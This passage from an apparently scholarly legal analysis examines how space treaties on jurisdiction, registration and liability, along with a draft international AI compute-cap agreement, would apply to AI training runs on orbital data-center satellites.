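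The remaining school, to which Cheng belongs, holds a state responsible for activities under its jurisdiction, because these are the activities it has the legal means to control. A state can have jurisdiction over a satellite operator because the operator is its national or works from its territory, or because the state has registered the satellite under Article VIII. Von der Dunk finds support for this view in the Moon Agreement and in UN resolutions on satellite broadcasting and remote sensing.

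In the example, each of the three countries has jurisdiction on one of these grounds. Cheng would look for the state with the strongest connection. Von der Dunk accepts that several states can be responsible at once, and reads "the appropriate State" as requiring at least one of them to do the licensing and supervising. On his view, other governments can hold more states to account for a breach of a compute cap, but each of the three can leave the supervision to the others unless they agree on who will do it.

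States have not agreed on which of them answers for a private satellite. Von der Dunk observes that every state that licenses private space activities has treated itself as an appropriate state, but their laws differ widely in whom they cover. Lawyers who advise data-center companies also start with different states. In *In orbit*, Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) begin with the state of registry and expect overlapping claims of authority over constellations built through cross-border supply chains. In *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026), the law firm Foley Hoag treats the authority of the launching states as the minimum.

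That minimum may be smaller than it sounds. Von der Dunk explains that if Country B had launched the satellite without registering it, B would lose its legal control once the company's ground station in Country C took over. He recommends that a launching state in this position insist on being the state that registers the satellite.

An orbital data center also has customers, who choose what it computes while the operator keeps the satellite powered and pointed in the right direction. Suppose a laboratory in Country D rents the satellite over the internet and trains a model on it. If the training run is an activity in outer space, D has jurisdiction over it because the laboratory works from D's territory. The run could count as a space activity even though the laboratory is on the ground, since people conduct nearly all space activities from there. But nobody treats a driver who uses satellite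 navigation as a space operator, and D's government could argue that its laboratory is only a user too. A cap meant to make D answer for the run should therefore cover customers as well as operators.

### Responsibility and liability

Space law separates responsibility from liability. A state is responsible under Article VI when it breaks an obligation, so a secret training run that broke a compute cap could make a state responsible even if it harmed nobody and there was no damage to pay for. Article VII makes launching states liable for damage caused by their space object, even if they broke no rule. They would have to pay, for example, if a lawful satellite fell on a house abroad.

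The 1963 declaration already kept the two apart. Its fifth paragraph dealt with responsibility and its eighth with liability, and on the same day the General Assembly asked its space committee to draft a convention on liability, as the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* recounts. The result was the Liability Convention of 1972, whose main rules are these:

- A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim does not have to prove fault.
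- If the damage happens in space, to another state's space object or to people or property on board, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault.
- If two or more states launch an object together, each is liable for the whole damage. They can then divide the cost among themselves.
- Only states can claim under the Convention, through diplomatic channels and normally within a year. If talks fail for a year, either side can have a claims commission set up, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed to that.
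- The Convention does not cover damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals.

A launching state stays liable indefinitely, even after a satellite's sale to a foreign operator. Von der Dunk notes that the state can protect itself with a contract that obliges the operator to reimburse it. He also notes that the phrase "procures the launching" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a state procures a launch when one of its private companies buys one. British law took a broad view of procurement, and critics complained that even a bank that financed a satellite might need a licence. By contrast, the state whose territory hosts a launch is always liable, so every launch from land has at least one liable state.

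Fault is hard to establish in orbit. Foley Hoag describes a near miss between a Starlink satellite and the European Space Agency's Aeolus satellite. The two operators had not agreed on how to decide which satellite should move, or on how likely a collision had to be before one did. A bug in Starlink's paging system also kept its operator from learning that the risk had risen. The agency's head of space safety concluded that nobody was at fault. Bartz argues that states with laws on private space activities could claim a smaller share of the fault than states without them, which would give governments a reason to supervise.

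### The Cosmos 954 claim

The best-known claim for damage from a space object arose from Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over a large area. Canada and the United States searched for the pieces for months, and the operation cost Canada almost C$14 million.

In January 1979 Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union for only the extra costs of the search and cleanup, under the Liability Convention and general principles of international law. The debris had killed nobody and destroyed no buildings, so Canada argued that radioactive material that made land unfit for use was damage to property. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

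The two governments settled, so no commission ruled on whether Canada's definition of damage was correct. It was also clear that the satellite had caused the contamination, because its pieces were lying on the ground. That matters for data centers, where causation may be harder to prove.

### Is harm from an orbit-trained model damage by a space object?

The Liability Convention defines damage as "loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health", or as loss of or damage to property. Some of the harm that people fear from advanced AI would meet this definition. If somebody used a model trained in orbit to make a biological weapon that killed people on the ground, the deaths would count as damage, and liability for damage on the ground is absolute. But a claimant would struggle to show that the space object caused the deaths.

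The best argument for liability is that the Liability Convention covers damage "caused by" a space object and does not require a physical impact. It defines a space object to include its component parts. The chips used to train the model are component parts, and the model would not exist without them.

The satellite's connection to the deaths is indirect, however. It produced a file of weights, which is not part of the satellite, the operator sent the file to the ground, and somebody there deliberately used the model to do harm. The broad reading would also have strange results, because a launching state would owe compensation without fault for a model trained in orbit but not for an identical model trained on its own territory. A country that had merely hosted the launch would have to pay as well. States that agreed to pay for falling debris are unlikely to accept that they had agreed to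 this, and a commission would probably reject the claim.

The link is closer when the satellite runs the model while the harm occurs. If a model on board steered its satellite into another one, the collision would fall under the Convention, and the claimant would have to prove fault. If a model in orbit carried out a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's equipment, the case would be an intermediate one. Patients could die as a direct result of what the satellite was doing, but the attack would have passed through ground networks and other people's computers.

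Many likely losses would not qualify under the Convention even if the satellite clearly caused them. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that it was designed for physical damage and does not address purely economic loss, such as the cost of an interrupted service. They also doubt that it suits data breaches or the loss of stored data, and advise companies to allocate these risks by contract. Such contracts do not help people harmed by a model who are not party to them.

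If a cap were in force, the law of responsibility would offer those strangers' governments a better route. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, a state must make full reparation for injury caused by its wrongful act, whether or not a space object caused the injury. A government could claim that the run broke the cap and that the resulting model harmed its people. It would have to trace the harm to the run, which becomes difficult once other developers have copied or modified the model. It would also have to show that the breach was the state's own, so the claim could depend on whether Cheng or Schmeichel is right.

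## Whose law applies on board a satellite?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for private satellites. To enforce a compute cap in orbit, a government also needs legal power over the satellite, and Article VIII gives that power to the state that has the satellite on its register. Governments sometimes register satellites late or not at all. Even a government that registers a satellite promptly gains only the power to apply its own law on board, and it may have no law on AI training.

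### Jurisdiction and control

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a treaty party "on whose registry an object launched into outer space is carried" keeps jurisdiction and control over the object and any crew while in space. UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* contains the full text.

Jurisdiction is the legal power to make rules, judge disputes under them and enforce the result. Control is the power to direct the object, for example to move it to another orbit, load new software or switch it off. On a commercial satellite, the company steers, and the state controls the satellite by controlling the company. Many governments take a similar view. UNOOSA questioned 46 governments and the European Space Agency (ESA) for *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023). Many considered themselves the natural state of registry if they, or a company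 under their jurisdiction, had "their hands on the joystick". Some thought authority over the operator mattered more than technical control.

Tăiatu and Hobe explain in *Registration of Space Objects* that states register ships and aircraft so that their law continues to apply when the vehicle leaves their territory. Space law borrowed this idea. On their account, the law of the registering country applies on board a space object, and a state has to register the object to retain jurisdiction over it.

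The law of the sea gives a ship's flag state "exclusive" jurisdiction on the high seas, with a few exceptions, but Article VIII does not describe the state of registry's jurisdiction that way. Other states can therefore make rules for what happens on a satellite if they have a connection to it, such as the operator's nationality. However, a foreign government that enforced its rules by sending commands to take over the satellite would be exercising the control that Article VIII leaves with the state of registry. It can still fine the operator or seize the operator's property if either is in its territory.

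Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty refers only to a state's "registry", as the UN General Assembly did not adopt the Registration Convention until almost eight years later. A party to the treaty can therefore keep jurisdiction over a satellite by entering it in its own register, even if it never joins the Convention. The UN also accepts voluntary reports under a 1961 General Assembly resolution, and by 2023 Kenya and Thailand had reported this way without joining the Convention.

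### Which state registers a satellite

Under the Registration Convention, a launching state must keep a register, tell the UN Secretary-General that the register exists, and enter in it every object launched into Earth orbit or beyond. The state decides what else to include in the register and how to run it. One government in UNOOSA's study records its satellites in an annex to its aircraft register.

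Launching states that share a satellite must agree on a single state of registry, which avoids giving two governments the same powers over it. The Convention requires them to keep Article VIII in mind, but it allows them to make separate agreements about jurisdiction and control. The state of registry could therefore agree to share some of its powers with another launching state.

The Convention has no procedure for launching states that cannot agree on which of them should register an object, or that never discuss it. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), adopted as Resolution 62/101 in December 2007, was meant to fill this gap. It recommends that, if there is no prior agreement, the state hosting the launch contact the other possible launching states. In a joint launch, each object should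 go on the register of the state responsible for its operation under Article VI. For an orbital data center, the state that supervises the operator would then also have legal power over the satellite.

The resolution is not binding and, according to its preamble, is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention. It also cannot help when the supervising state is not a launching state. One government told UNOOSA that it accepts responsibility under Article VI for satellites its companies operate, but does not register those it had no part in launching. Some governments list such satellites on a "supplementary" register, but this probably does not give them Article VIII powers, because the Convention defines the state of registry as a launching state.

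Governments choose the state of registry case by case. In UNOOSA's study, they considered who licensed the satellite, who owned or paid for it, who controlled it, and who could supervise the operator. Because of liability concerns, many states and some launch companies insist on knowing the state of registry before they launch a foreign satellite. A few host states have reluctantly registered a foreign satellite to avoid leaving what they called an "orphan satellite".

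The definition of a launching state also differs between language versions of the Convention. The Spanish text has *promueva* ("promotes") where the English has "procures", a discrepancy that Spanish-speaking officials pointed out to UNOOSA. A government that encouraged a launch without buying it might be a launching state under the Spanish text but not the English one.

### What the UN learns about a satellite

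The state of registry must send the UN five items "as soon as practicable":

- the name of the launching state or states;
- a designator for the object, or its registration number;
- the date and place of launch;
- the basic parameters of its orbit, which are the time it takes to go around, its tilt from the equator, and its highest and lowest points;
- the object's general function.

Anyone may consult this information. Only the "general function" concerns what a satellite does, and a government could meet that requirement with the word "computing". It does not have to report how many chips are on board, how fast they are, who rents them, or whether they train models or only run them.

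The state also does not have to report a change of use. Once a satellite is on the register, the state must send further notice only when the satellite has left orbit. The 2007 resolution recommends adding any useful information about function, but it mentions changes of function only for satellites that have passed to a new supervisor. If SpaceX kept a satellite and switched it from answering questions to training a model, even a government that followed the resolution fully would not have to report the change.

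The Convention allows a state of registry to send additional information at any time. Governments that agreed on a compute cap could use this clause to report chip counts without amending the Convention, though other parties would not have to do the same.

Another clause helps states find out whose satellite they are dealing with. If a state cannot identify an object that has damaged its property or people, or that may be "of a hazardous or deleterious nature", the other parties must help identify it as far as feasible, especially those with tracking stations. The drafters in the 1970s probably had falling debris and reactors in mind. A government worried about an unidentified data center could argue that the satellite is hazardous, but the other parties would have no duty to help find out what it computes.

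### Late and missing registrations

By September 2025, states had registered about 19,928 of the roughly 21,750 functional objects launched since the start of the space age, according to UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025). About 1,800, or one in twelve, were not registered with the UN. The proportion was almost the same in 2023, when the UN had registered 15,550 of nearly 17,000 satellites, but the number unregistered had grown by several hundred by 2025.

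More recent figures suggest that registration is falling behind. States registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to a UNOOSA post reproduced on Gondola, but 4,409 new payloads reached orbit that year, according to ESA's *Space Environment Report* (2026). UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a web page updated in February 2026, gives the registered share as only about 85%. That figure is undated and may be older than the update, but it would fit the shortfall in 2025.

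ESA (2026) counted about 28,570 satellites launched by 2 November 2026, about 15,800 of which still worked. If 85% to 91.5% of all those launched are registered, about 2,400 to 4,300 are missing from the UN's register.

Some missing entries are just late. UNOOSA found in 2023 that states had taken anywhere from days to years to register objects "as soon as practicable". According to ESA, delays are getting shorter and states have gone back to register old satellites. In February 2026 UNOOSA was still processing 24 submissions, including some from the United States, China and Russia, and the online index that lets governments look up registered objects was out of service.

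Starmind would add to the work of registering satellites. In the last two years before its 2040 deadline, SpaceX would have to launch nearly a hundred times as many satellites a year as the UN registered in its record year. Governments have already discussed with UNOOSA whether to register such satellites one by one or in batches. Batches would save work, but a batch entry might not show which satellites in a mixed constellation carry chips, and an inspector would need to know that.

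Delays in reporting satellites to the UN are long compared with a training run. A Starmind satellite could break the strictest proposed cap within weeks, before the UN had any record of the satellite. The state of registry keeps its jurisdiction even if it reports late, because jurisdiction depends on its national register. Until then, however, other governments cannot look up which state to complain to.

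If no state has registered a satellite, Article VIII gives no state jurisdiction over it. Lala (2008), in *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations*, found that about 15% of satellites in geostationary orbit were unregistered at the end of 2007. Most of them belonged to commercial operators or to states outside the Convention.

An unregistered satellite is still subject to some law. Its operator is a company under some government's jurisdiction, and Article VI requires the appropriate state to authorize and supervise that company. The launching states remain liable for damage. The company still owns the satellite, because under Article VIII being in space does not affect ownership. A government could order the operator to stop running an unregistered data center, but it could not rely on Article VIII for authority over the satellite itself.

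A launching state that is party to the Convention breaks it by failing to register a satellite, but Hobe notes that the text specifies no consequence. The proposed EU Space Act may create one. Lupi and de Sá e Frade report that, under the drafts as of July 2026, certain companies could sell data from space in the EU only if the satellites that generated it were on the EU's register. An operator with European customers would then lose money by staying off that register.

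### Is orbital computing in a legal vacuum?

Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, thinks data centers escape the law once they are in orbit, and he calls such satellites "Legal Ghost Ships". In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026), he imagines a data breach 500 kilometers up and asks which regulator could issue a warrant. A court on Earth cannot seize the server, and an inspector cannot board the satellite. The launching state has no treaty duty to enforce another country's privacy law.

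Sharma's argument rests partly on a misreading of Article VI. He takes it to place a satellite under the supervision of its launching state, but the article refers to the "appropriate" state, which may be a different one. He also accepts that the United States would keep jurisdiction and control over a SpaceX satellite, which is hard to reconcile with a legal vacuum.

Lupi and de Sá e Frade, who advise space companies, reply that orbital data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum". The law of the state of registry applies first, and other countries' laws may apply as well. For example, if a satellite registered outside the European Union processes the personal data of EU residents, this might count as sending the data abroad under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That requires safeguards that are hard to apply to automatic processing in orbit.

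Many privacy laws can apply in orbit because they depend on whose data a company handles rather than where it handles the data. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, points out that a New York law requires companies to report a breach of New York residents' data wherever the company is. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. She argues that the GDPR may also apply on board any satellite that an EU country registers, because European regulators already accept that it applies on ships registered in the EU.

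Sharma has a stronger point about enforcement. Giannoni-Crystal distinguishes the authority to regulate from the ability to enforce, and even on Earth a regulator's authority can far exceed its ability to enforce. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its data processing. The app disappeared from app stores, but the website stayed accessible because DeepSeek had no presence in the EU and would not cooperate.

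Giannoni-Crystal nevertheless expects that privacy regulators can act against orbital data centers for now, because operators need ground stations, assets or customers somewhere. She thinks this could change if links between satellites let operators do without them. SpaceX is a long way from being able to do that. An American court could order the company to hand over its records or shut down a Starmind satellite, without having to seize the satellite.

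A compute cap would have less reach than a privacy law. New York can claim an interest in a foreign satellite because its residents' data is on board, but a limit on FLOP protects no particular group of residents. To apply its cap to a satellite, a government would usually need some other link, through the operator, the customer or the register. The state of registry therefore matters more for compute than for privacy.

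### Does the law change as a satellite passes overhead?

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, passing over different countries each time. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, the chief legal officer of the space company Aetherflux, worries about what this means for customers. He describes an American bank that runs its fraud-detection model on a satellite, which passes over a country under US sanctions twenty minutes after the data leaves New York. Yaffe thinks that, on a very cautious reading of the rules on data, the bank may have exported its data to that country.

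Space law is clearer on this question than the rules on data are. The law on board a satellite does not change with each border it crosses, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim any part of space. A satellite flying over Brazil is therefore not in Brazil. The treaties do not fix the height at which a country's airspace ends, but a satellite at 500 kilometers is well above it by any ordinary account.

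Yaffe proposes to remove the remaining doubt with a "digital flag state" rule. American regulators would treat a satellite licensed in the United States as American territory for privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down, and flying over a country would have no legal effect. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The rule would benefit Yaffe's company by making cautious customers such as banks easier to win.

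Article VIII supports part of this. It lets the United States apply its law to a satellite on its register, wherever the satellite is. But it does not make the satellite American territory, and because the jurisdiction it grants is not expressly exclusive, it does not require other countries to wait until the data reaches the ground before applying their own laws. The United States could adopt Yaffe's rule for its own agencies, but it could not impose the rule on the European Union.

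A rule that left a satellite subject only to its flag state would help a compute cap if that state had joined the cap. If it had not, other governments would have given up one of their arguments for acting against the operator.

### What domestic law has to add

Jurisdiction lets a state apply its law in orbit, but its legislature may still have to extend a law there expressly. Patents, for example, are territorial, so using an invention abroad normally does not infringe an American patent. A satellite on the American register is under American jurisdiction but outside American territory, which leaves doubt about whether an American patent protects an invention on board.

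Congress addressed this question for patents in November 1990 by adding section 105 to Title 35 of the U.S. Code. The section treats an invention made, used or sold in space on an object under the "jurisdiction or control" of the United States as if it had been made, used or sold within the United States. The rule also covers the object's components, which on an orbital data center would include the chips.

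The act makes two exceptions. The first is for objects that an international agreement identifies and treats differently. The second is for objects on a foreign state's register under the Registration Convention, which come under American patent law only if the United States and that state specifically agree. The act did not apply to anything launched before it was passed.

Stevens and Hopfinger, two American patent lawyers, write that the act made the United States the only country that generally applies its patent law to its objects in space. If they are right, other states of registry had the same power under Article VIII but did not use it as broadly.

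A law that forbade training above a certain size "in the United States" could have the same problem as the patent statute before 1990. American courts usually presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, so SpaceX's lawyers could argue that a run on a Starmind satellite took place outside it. Congress could prevent that argument with a clause, modeled on section 105, that treats a training run on a space object under American jurisdiction or control as a run in the United States.

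Congress would need to think more about the exceptions. If it copied the one for foreign registers, an American company could avoid the limit by having another launching state register its satellites. Exempting satellites already in orbit would do less harm in the long run, because SpaceX designs Starmind satellites to last five years. But one satellite could perform many times 10^24 FLOP in that time.

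### A station with several states of registry

The International Space Station shows how states can divide jurisdiction over a single structure. In January 1998, fifteen governments signed the agreement that governs it. Under Article 5, which Japan's space agency JAXA presents on its page *Article 5 Registration; Jurisdiction and Control*, each partner registers the parts of the station that it supplies, with ESA registering those from Europe. The partner keeps jurisdiction and control over those parts, and over its own nationals anywhere on the station.

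A Canadian astronaut working in the Japanese laboratory is therefore under Canada's jurisdiction, while the laboratory is under Japan's. Article VIII alone would give the state that registered an object jurisdiction over its crew. The partners could agree otherwise because the Registration Convention lets launching states make their own agreements on jurisdiction.

An orbital data center could be built in the same way. Starcloud wants to dock computing modules to a central spine, and the Convention does not require all the modules to come from one country. If three states each supplied and registered a module, the Space Station's rule would place each module under the law of the state that registered it.

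Registering each module separately would not settle who adds up the computation. Suppose three states each registered one module, and each module performed 4 × 10^23 FLOP of the same training run. The run would total 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, above the strictest proposed cap, but no state would find an excess in its own module. On the Space Station, each partner's jurisdiction over its modules is subject to the rest of the Station agreement. The states behind a shared data center could likewise make their jurisdiction subject to an agreement that requires each state to give the others its module's computing logs and names one state to count the total. The Station agreement also gives each partner jurisdiction over its nationals on board. A data center would have no crew, but the states could adapt this rule to companies that rent its chips, so that a customer's home state could also demand the records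 of a run.

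## Would a compute cap reach satellites through the existing space treaties?

The space treaties do not limit computing. But if a state accepted a binding compute cap, the Outer Space Treaty would oblige it to respect the cap in orbit and make it responsible for what its companies do there. The satellites covered would then depend on how the cap's drafters described each state's responsibility. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed draft so far, had data centers on the ground in mind. Their wording would cover an American company's satellite, though some borderline cases are unclear. It would also make most orbital data centers illegal, apparently unintentionally.

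### Does the Outer Space Treaty limit computing itself?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires each state to ensure that its national activities in space comply with the treaty's provisions. A state would therefore breach that duty over an orbital training run only if the run violated one of those provisions, and none mentions computing. A government that wanted to object anyway would probably cite Articles IV, I and IX.

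Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, as published by UNOOSA, forbids states from placing in orbit nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction". Its bans on military bases and weapons tests apply only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, so even a military data center may lawfully orbit the Earth. The government could argue that a sufficiently powerful AI model is itself a weapon of mass destruction. The draft agreement gives this argument some support because it defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

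The argument that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit covers AI models is weak. A UN commission agreed in 1948 that weapons of mass destruction are atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. A general-purpose model does not become a weapon because somebody could misuse it. Even if a model did qualify, the ban would apply to the finished model, and nobody can tell beforehand how much training will produce one, which is why the drafters of compute caps count FLOP.

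Article I of the Outer Space Treaty provides no basis for a numerical compute cap. It requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries, and one could argue that a dangerous training run benefits nobody. But it also makes space free for every state to use, and the operator's government would rely on that provision.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests in space. A state must also consult others before it or its nationals do anything there that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful activities. A training run does not disturb neighboring satellites, and the harm people fear from it would mostly happen on the ground. If a state had reason to think that a model would seize control of other operators' satellites, it would have to consult their governments, but it would not have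 to stop the run.

States could add a compute cap to the Outer Space Treaty. Under Article XV, any party may propose an amendment, which takes effect once a majority of parties accept it and binds only those that do. The treaty has 118 parties, so 60 would have to accept. Scher and colleagues note that states have never formally amended the treaty and have negotiated new ones instead. A cap set up in a separate agreement would need only two governments to begin.

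### How a separate cap would apply in orbit

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to carry on their space activities "in accordance with international law, including the Charter of the United Nations". The international law that binds a state includes the treaties it has joined. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) states the old rule that a treaty in force binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith. The argument for applying a cap in orbit then has four steps:

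1. A state accepts a compute cap in a binding treaty.
2. Article III obliges the state to follow that treaty in space.
3. Article VI makes the state responsible for what its companies do there.
4. Article VIII gives the state jurisdiction over the satellites on its register, so a cap that applies "within its jurisdiction" covers them.

The first step fails if the cap is only a political promise, as the joint US-China statements on AI so far appear to be. Scher and colleagues imagine a path to their agreement that begins with a joint declaration and voluntary commitments and reaches a formal agreement only in its fourth stage. A government that broke a voluntary commitment in orbit would not be breaking international law, so Article III would add no legal obligation.

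The second step is sound, but Article III applies a cap in space only on the cap's own terms. If the cap covered only data centers on each party's soil, Article III would not extend it to satellites. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is presumed to bind each party in respect of its territory unless the parties intended something else, and a satellite is in no state's territory. If the drafters did not mention jurisdiction, nationality or space, a party could therefore argue that they meant the cap to apply only on the ground.

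Article III probably would not let every party to the Outer Space Treaty complain about a broken cap. If an American satellite broke a cap that only the United States and China had signed, China would have a claim. Brazil, as a party to the Outer Space Treaty, might argue that the United States had violated Article III and so wronged Brazil too, but this reading seems too broad. It would turn every bilateral treaty that touches on space into a promise to 118 states, and nothing suggests that the negotiators of the 1960s wanted that.

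The third step depends on the dispute between Bin Cheng and Curtis Schmeichel over Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The article first makes states responsible for national activities, without limiting that responsibility to breaches of the treaty. If private activities count as the state's own, as Cheng thought, a company that exceeds the cap puts its state in breach directly, and Article III is hardly needed. The article's second part, a duty to ensure that national activities conform to the treaty, is narrower. This duty covers a cap only through Article III, one of the provisions those activities must conform to. On Schmeichel's reading, a company's breach would not automatically be the state's.

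The fourth step is a matter of wording.

### Whom the draft agreement would bind

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains the cap. Each party promises not to conduct training runs above the thresholds, "and to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. This wording covers satellites better than any other in the draft, because it depends on who trains the model, not on where the chips are. SpaceX is within American jurisdiction wherever its satellites fly. The duty to report in advance any run above 10^22 FLOP has the same scope.

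The phrase is harder to apply when a customer rents the chips. If a laboratory in a country outside the agreement trains a model on an American satellite, the laboratory conducts the run, and the satellite company could say that it only supplied computing. Scher and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with forbidden research, and a separate part of their draft bars parties from assisting it, for example by hosting it or providing controlled chips. The notes give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article on training has no such rule.

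Article I of the draft requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A satellite in orbit is outside every state's borders, and whether it is within a jurisdiction depends on what the word means. "Jurisdiction" often means a place with its own laws, and the same article seems to use it that way when it refers to "non-Party states and jurisdictions". But the word can also mean legal power, which a state of registry has over its satellite.

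Article 31 of the Vienna Convention contains the rules for choosing between the two meanings. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also takes account of other rules of international law that apply between the parties. China is a party to the Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

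Most of these considerations favor covering registered satellites. If "jurisdictions" meant only territory, it would add little to "borders". The United States and China are both parties to the Outer Space Treaty, whose Article VIII uses "jurisdiction" for a state's power over a satellite on its register. The agreement is meant to stop superintelligence from being developed anywhere, and its drafters treat one breakout by anyone as unacceptable. Leaving a large and growing class of AI hardware outside the agreement would defeat that purpose.

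Other passages favor the narrower meaning. A party must grant inspectors access if it is "the nation in which the site is present", and the yearly limit on inspections counts those in a party's "territory". A party that withdraws must remove its larger groups of chips from its "territory". Elsewhere the parties recognize that superintelligence developed "anywhere on earth" would threaten them all. That phrase is surely just an idiom, but a government that wanted to exempt its satellites could cite it. The ban on large training runs probably covers registered satellites, though a careful drafter would say so explicitly instead of relying on the interpretation of one word.

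In their online summary of the draft, Scher and colleagues say they plan to study further how signatories, and groups outside the signatories' jurisdiction, might get around the agreement.

### A rule on hardware that satellites cannot meet

Article V of the draft is much harder to apply. Each party must ensure that every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction is in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement. Inspectors must have physical access to each facility, and the draft suggests, as an example, that they be able to reach it within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

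A Starmind satellite far exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. If it is within American jurisdiction, the draft would require the United States to keep it in a facility that people can visit, which is impossible in orbit. The 12-hour example is optional, but the draft requires physical access. Read literally, it would allow small computing satellites and ban large ones, even those that never trained anything.

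Some of the other duties in Article V would also be difficult to carry out:

- Parties must consolidate their chips into declared facilities within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. A satellite already in orbit could not be moved into one.
- The agency must approve every transfer of chips, with at least 14 days' notice. A launch would presumably count as a transfer.
- Broken chips count as working ones until the agency has certified their destruction. A company that let an old satellite burn up in the atmosphere would need approval first.

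The draft also allows training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility" have approved them. At the speeds Nvidia gives for the ground version of its rack, a single Starmind satellite would pass 10^22 FLOP in four to ten hours. Because inspectors could not be on board, an operator that followed the draft could run finished models in orbit or adjust them slightly, but could not do any training that needs approval.

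SpaceX's lawyers would argue that Article V cannot apply to satellites because the drafters were thinking of buildings. They might be right about the drafters. But if satellites were exempt, the largest groups of uninspected chips would be in orbit, which the agreement exists to prevent. An interpreter guided by that purpose would more likely apply the ban to satellites. Applying the ban would destroy an industry, and exempting satellites would leave a large gap in the agreement, so governments should not want either result by default. If they adopt this draft, they should decide openly whether satellites may carry large groups of chips, and on what conditions.

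### What earlier treaties did

The nearest precedent is the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), usually called the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control" in listed environments that include outer space.

This wording avoids most of the difficulties in the draft agreement. It names space, so nobody can argue that the parties meant only the ground. It also includes "control", which covers a satellite that a state commands but has not registered. The three verbs cover conduct by the state and by others. Three and a half years later, states used "jurisdiction" and "control" again in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, so a cap with the same phrase would fit easily with the law on registered satellites.

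The test ban's second paragraph also requires parties to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" such explosions anywhere. In a compute cap, a similar rule would apply to a company that sold chips for an illegal run, launched the satellite for it, or rented out a ground station. It would also cover the satellite operator in the foreign laboratory example.

A compute cap in orbit would be harder to enforce than the test ban, even with the same wording, because a training run on a satellite is much less conspicuous than a nuclear test. States could promise not to test in space partly because others would notice if they did. The test ban did not prohibit underground tests, which were difficult to detect from abroad, as Scher and colleagues point out.

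The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, deals more directly with private companies. The OPCW, the organization that administers it, explains that it covers private chemical firms as well as government facilities, so much depends on each country's own laws. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the relevant article, which gives each party three duties:

- It must prohibit people and companies from doing anything the Convention forbids, both on its own soil and wherever else international law recognizes its jurisdiction.
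- It must not permit forbidden activities in any place under its control.
- It must extend its criminal law to forbidden activities by its nationals anywhere in the world.

Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty recognizes a state's jurisdiction over space objects on its register, even though they are outside its borders. A cap that applied to any place under a party's jurisdiction would therefore cover satellites on that party's register, if a satellite counts as a place. The Partial Test Ban Treaty makes that reading easier to accept because it uses "place" and "outer space" in the same sentence.

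The third duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If an American company carried out a forbidden activity entirely abroad through a foreign subsidiary, its American employees could face prosecution at home, but this duty would not require the United States to prohibit the company's own part in it. This may not matter much for chemical weapons, because people have to make them and the threat of prison can deter those people. But a training run in orbit needs few people, and the company owns the chips, the data and the resulting model. A compute cap should therefore cover companies as well.

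Scher and colleagues drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention for their surprise inspections. They quote its rule that a party may ask to inspect a site "in the territory or in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of another party, but their own article requires access only from the nation where the site is. If they had kept the Convention's wording, their inspection rule would also have covered registered satellites.

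### A clause written for satellites

A cap could avoid these arguments by giving a party responsibility for a satellite on any of three grounds. Combined with the verbs of the test ban, the clause might be:

*Each party shall prohibit, prevent and not carry out any part of a training run above the limit on a space object*

- *that is on its register;*
- *that the party, its nationals or its companies operate, or use for the run; or*
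- *for which the party is a launching state.*

The words "any part" prevent several states from splitting one run among their registers to keep each share below the limit.

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state of registry has jurisdiction over a satellite regardless of who owns or rents it. A cap based on registry would therefore cover a foreign customer using a domestic satellite. It would not cover a satellite that is unregistered or whose state of registry is not a party.

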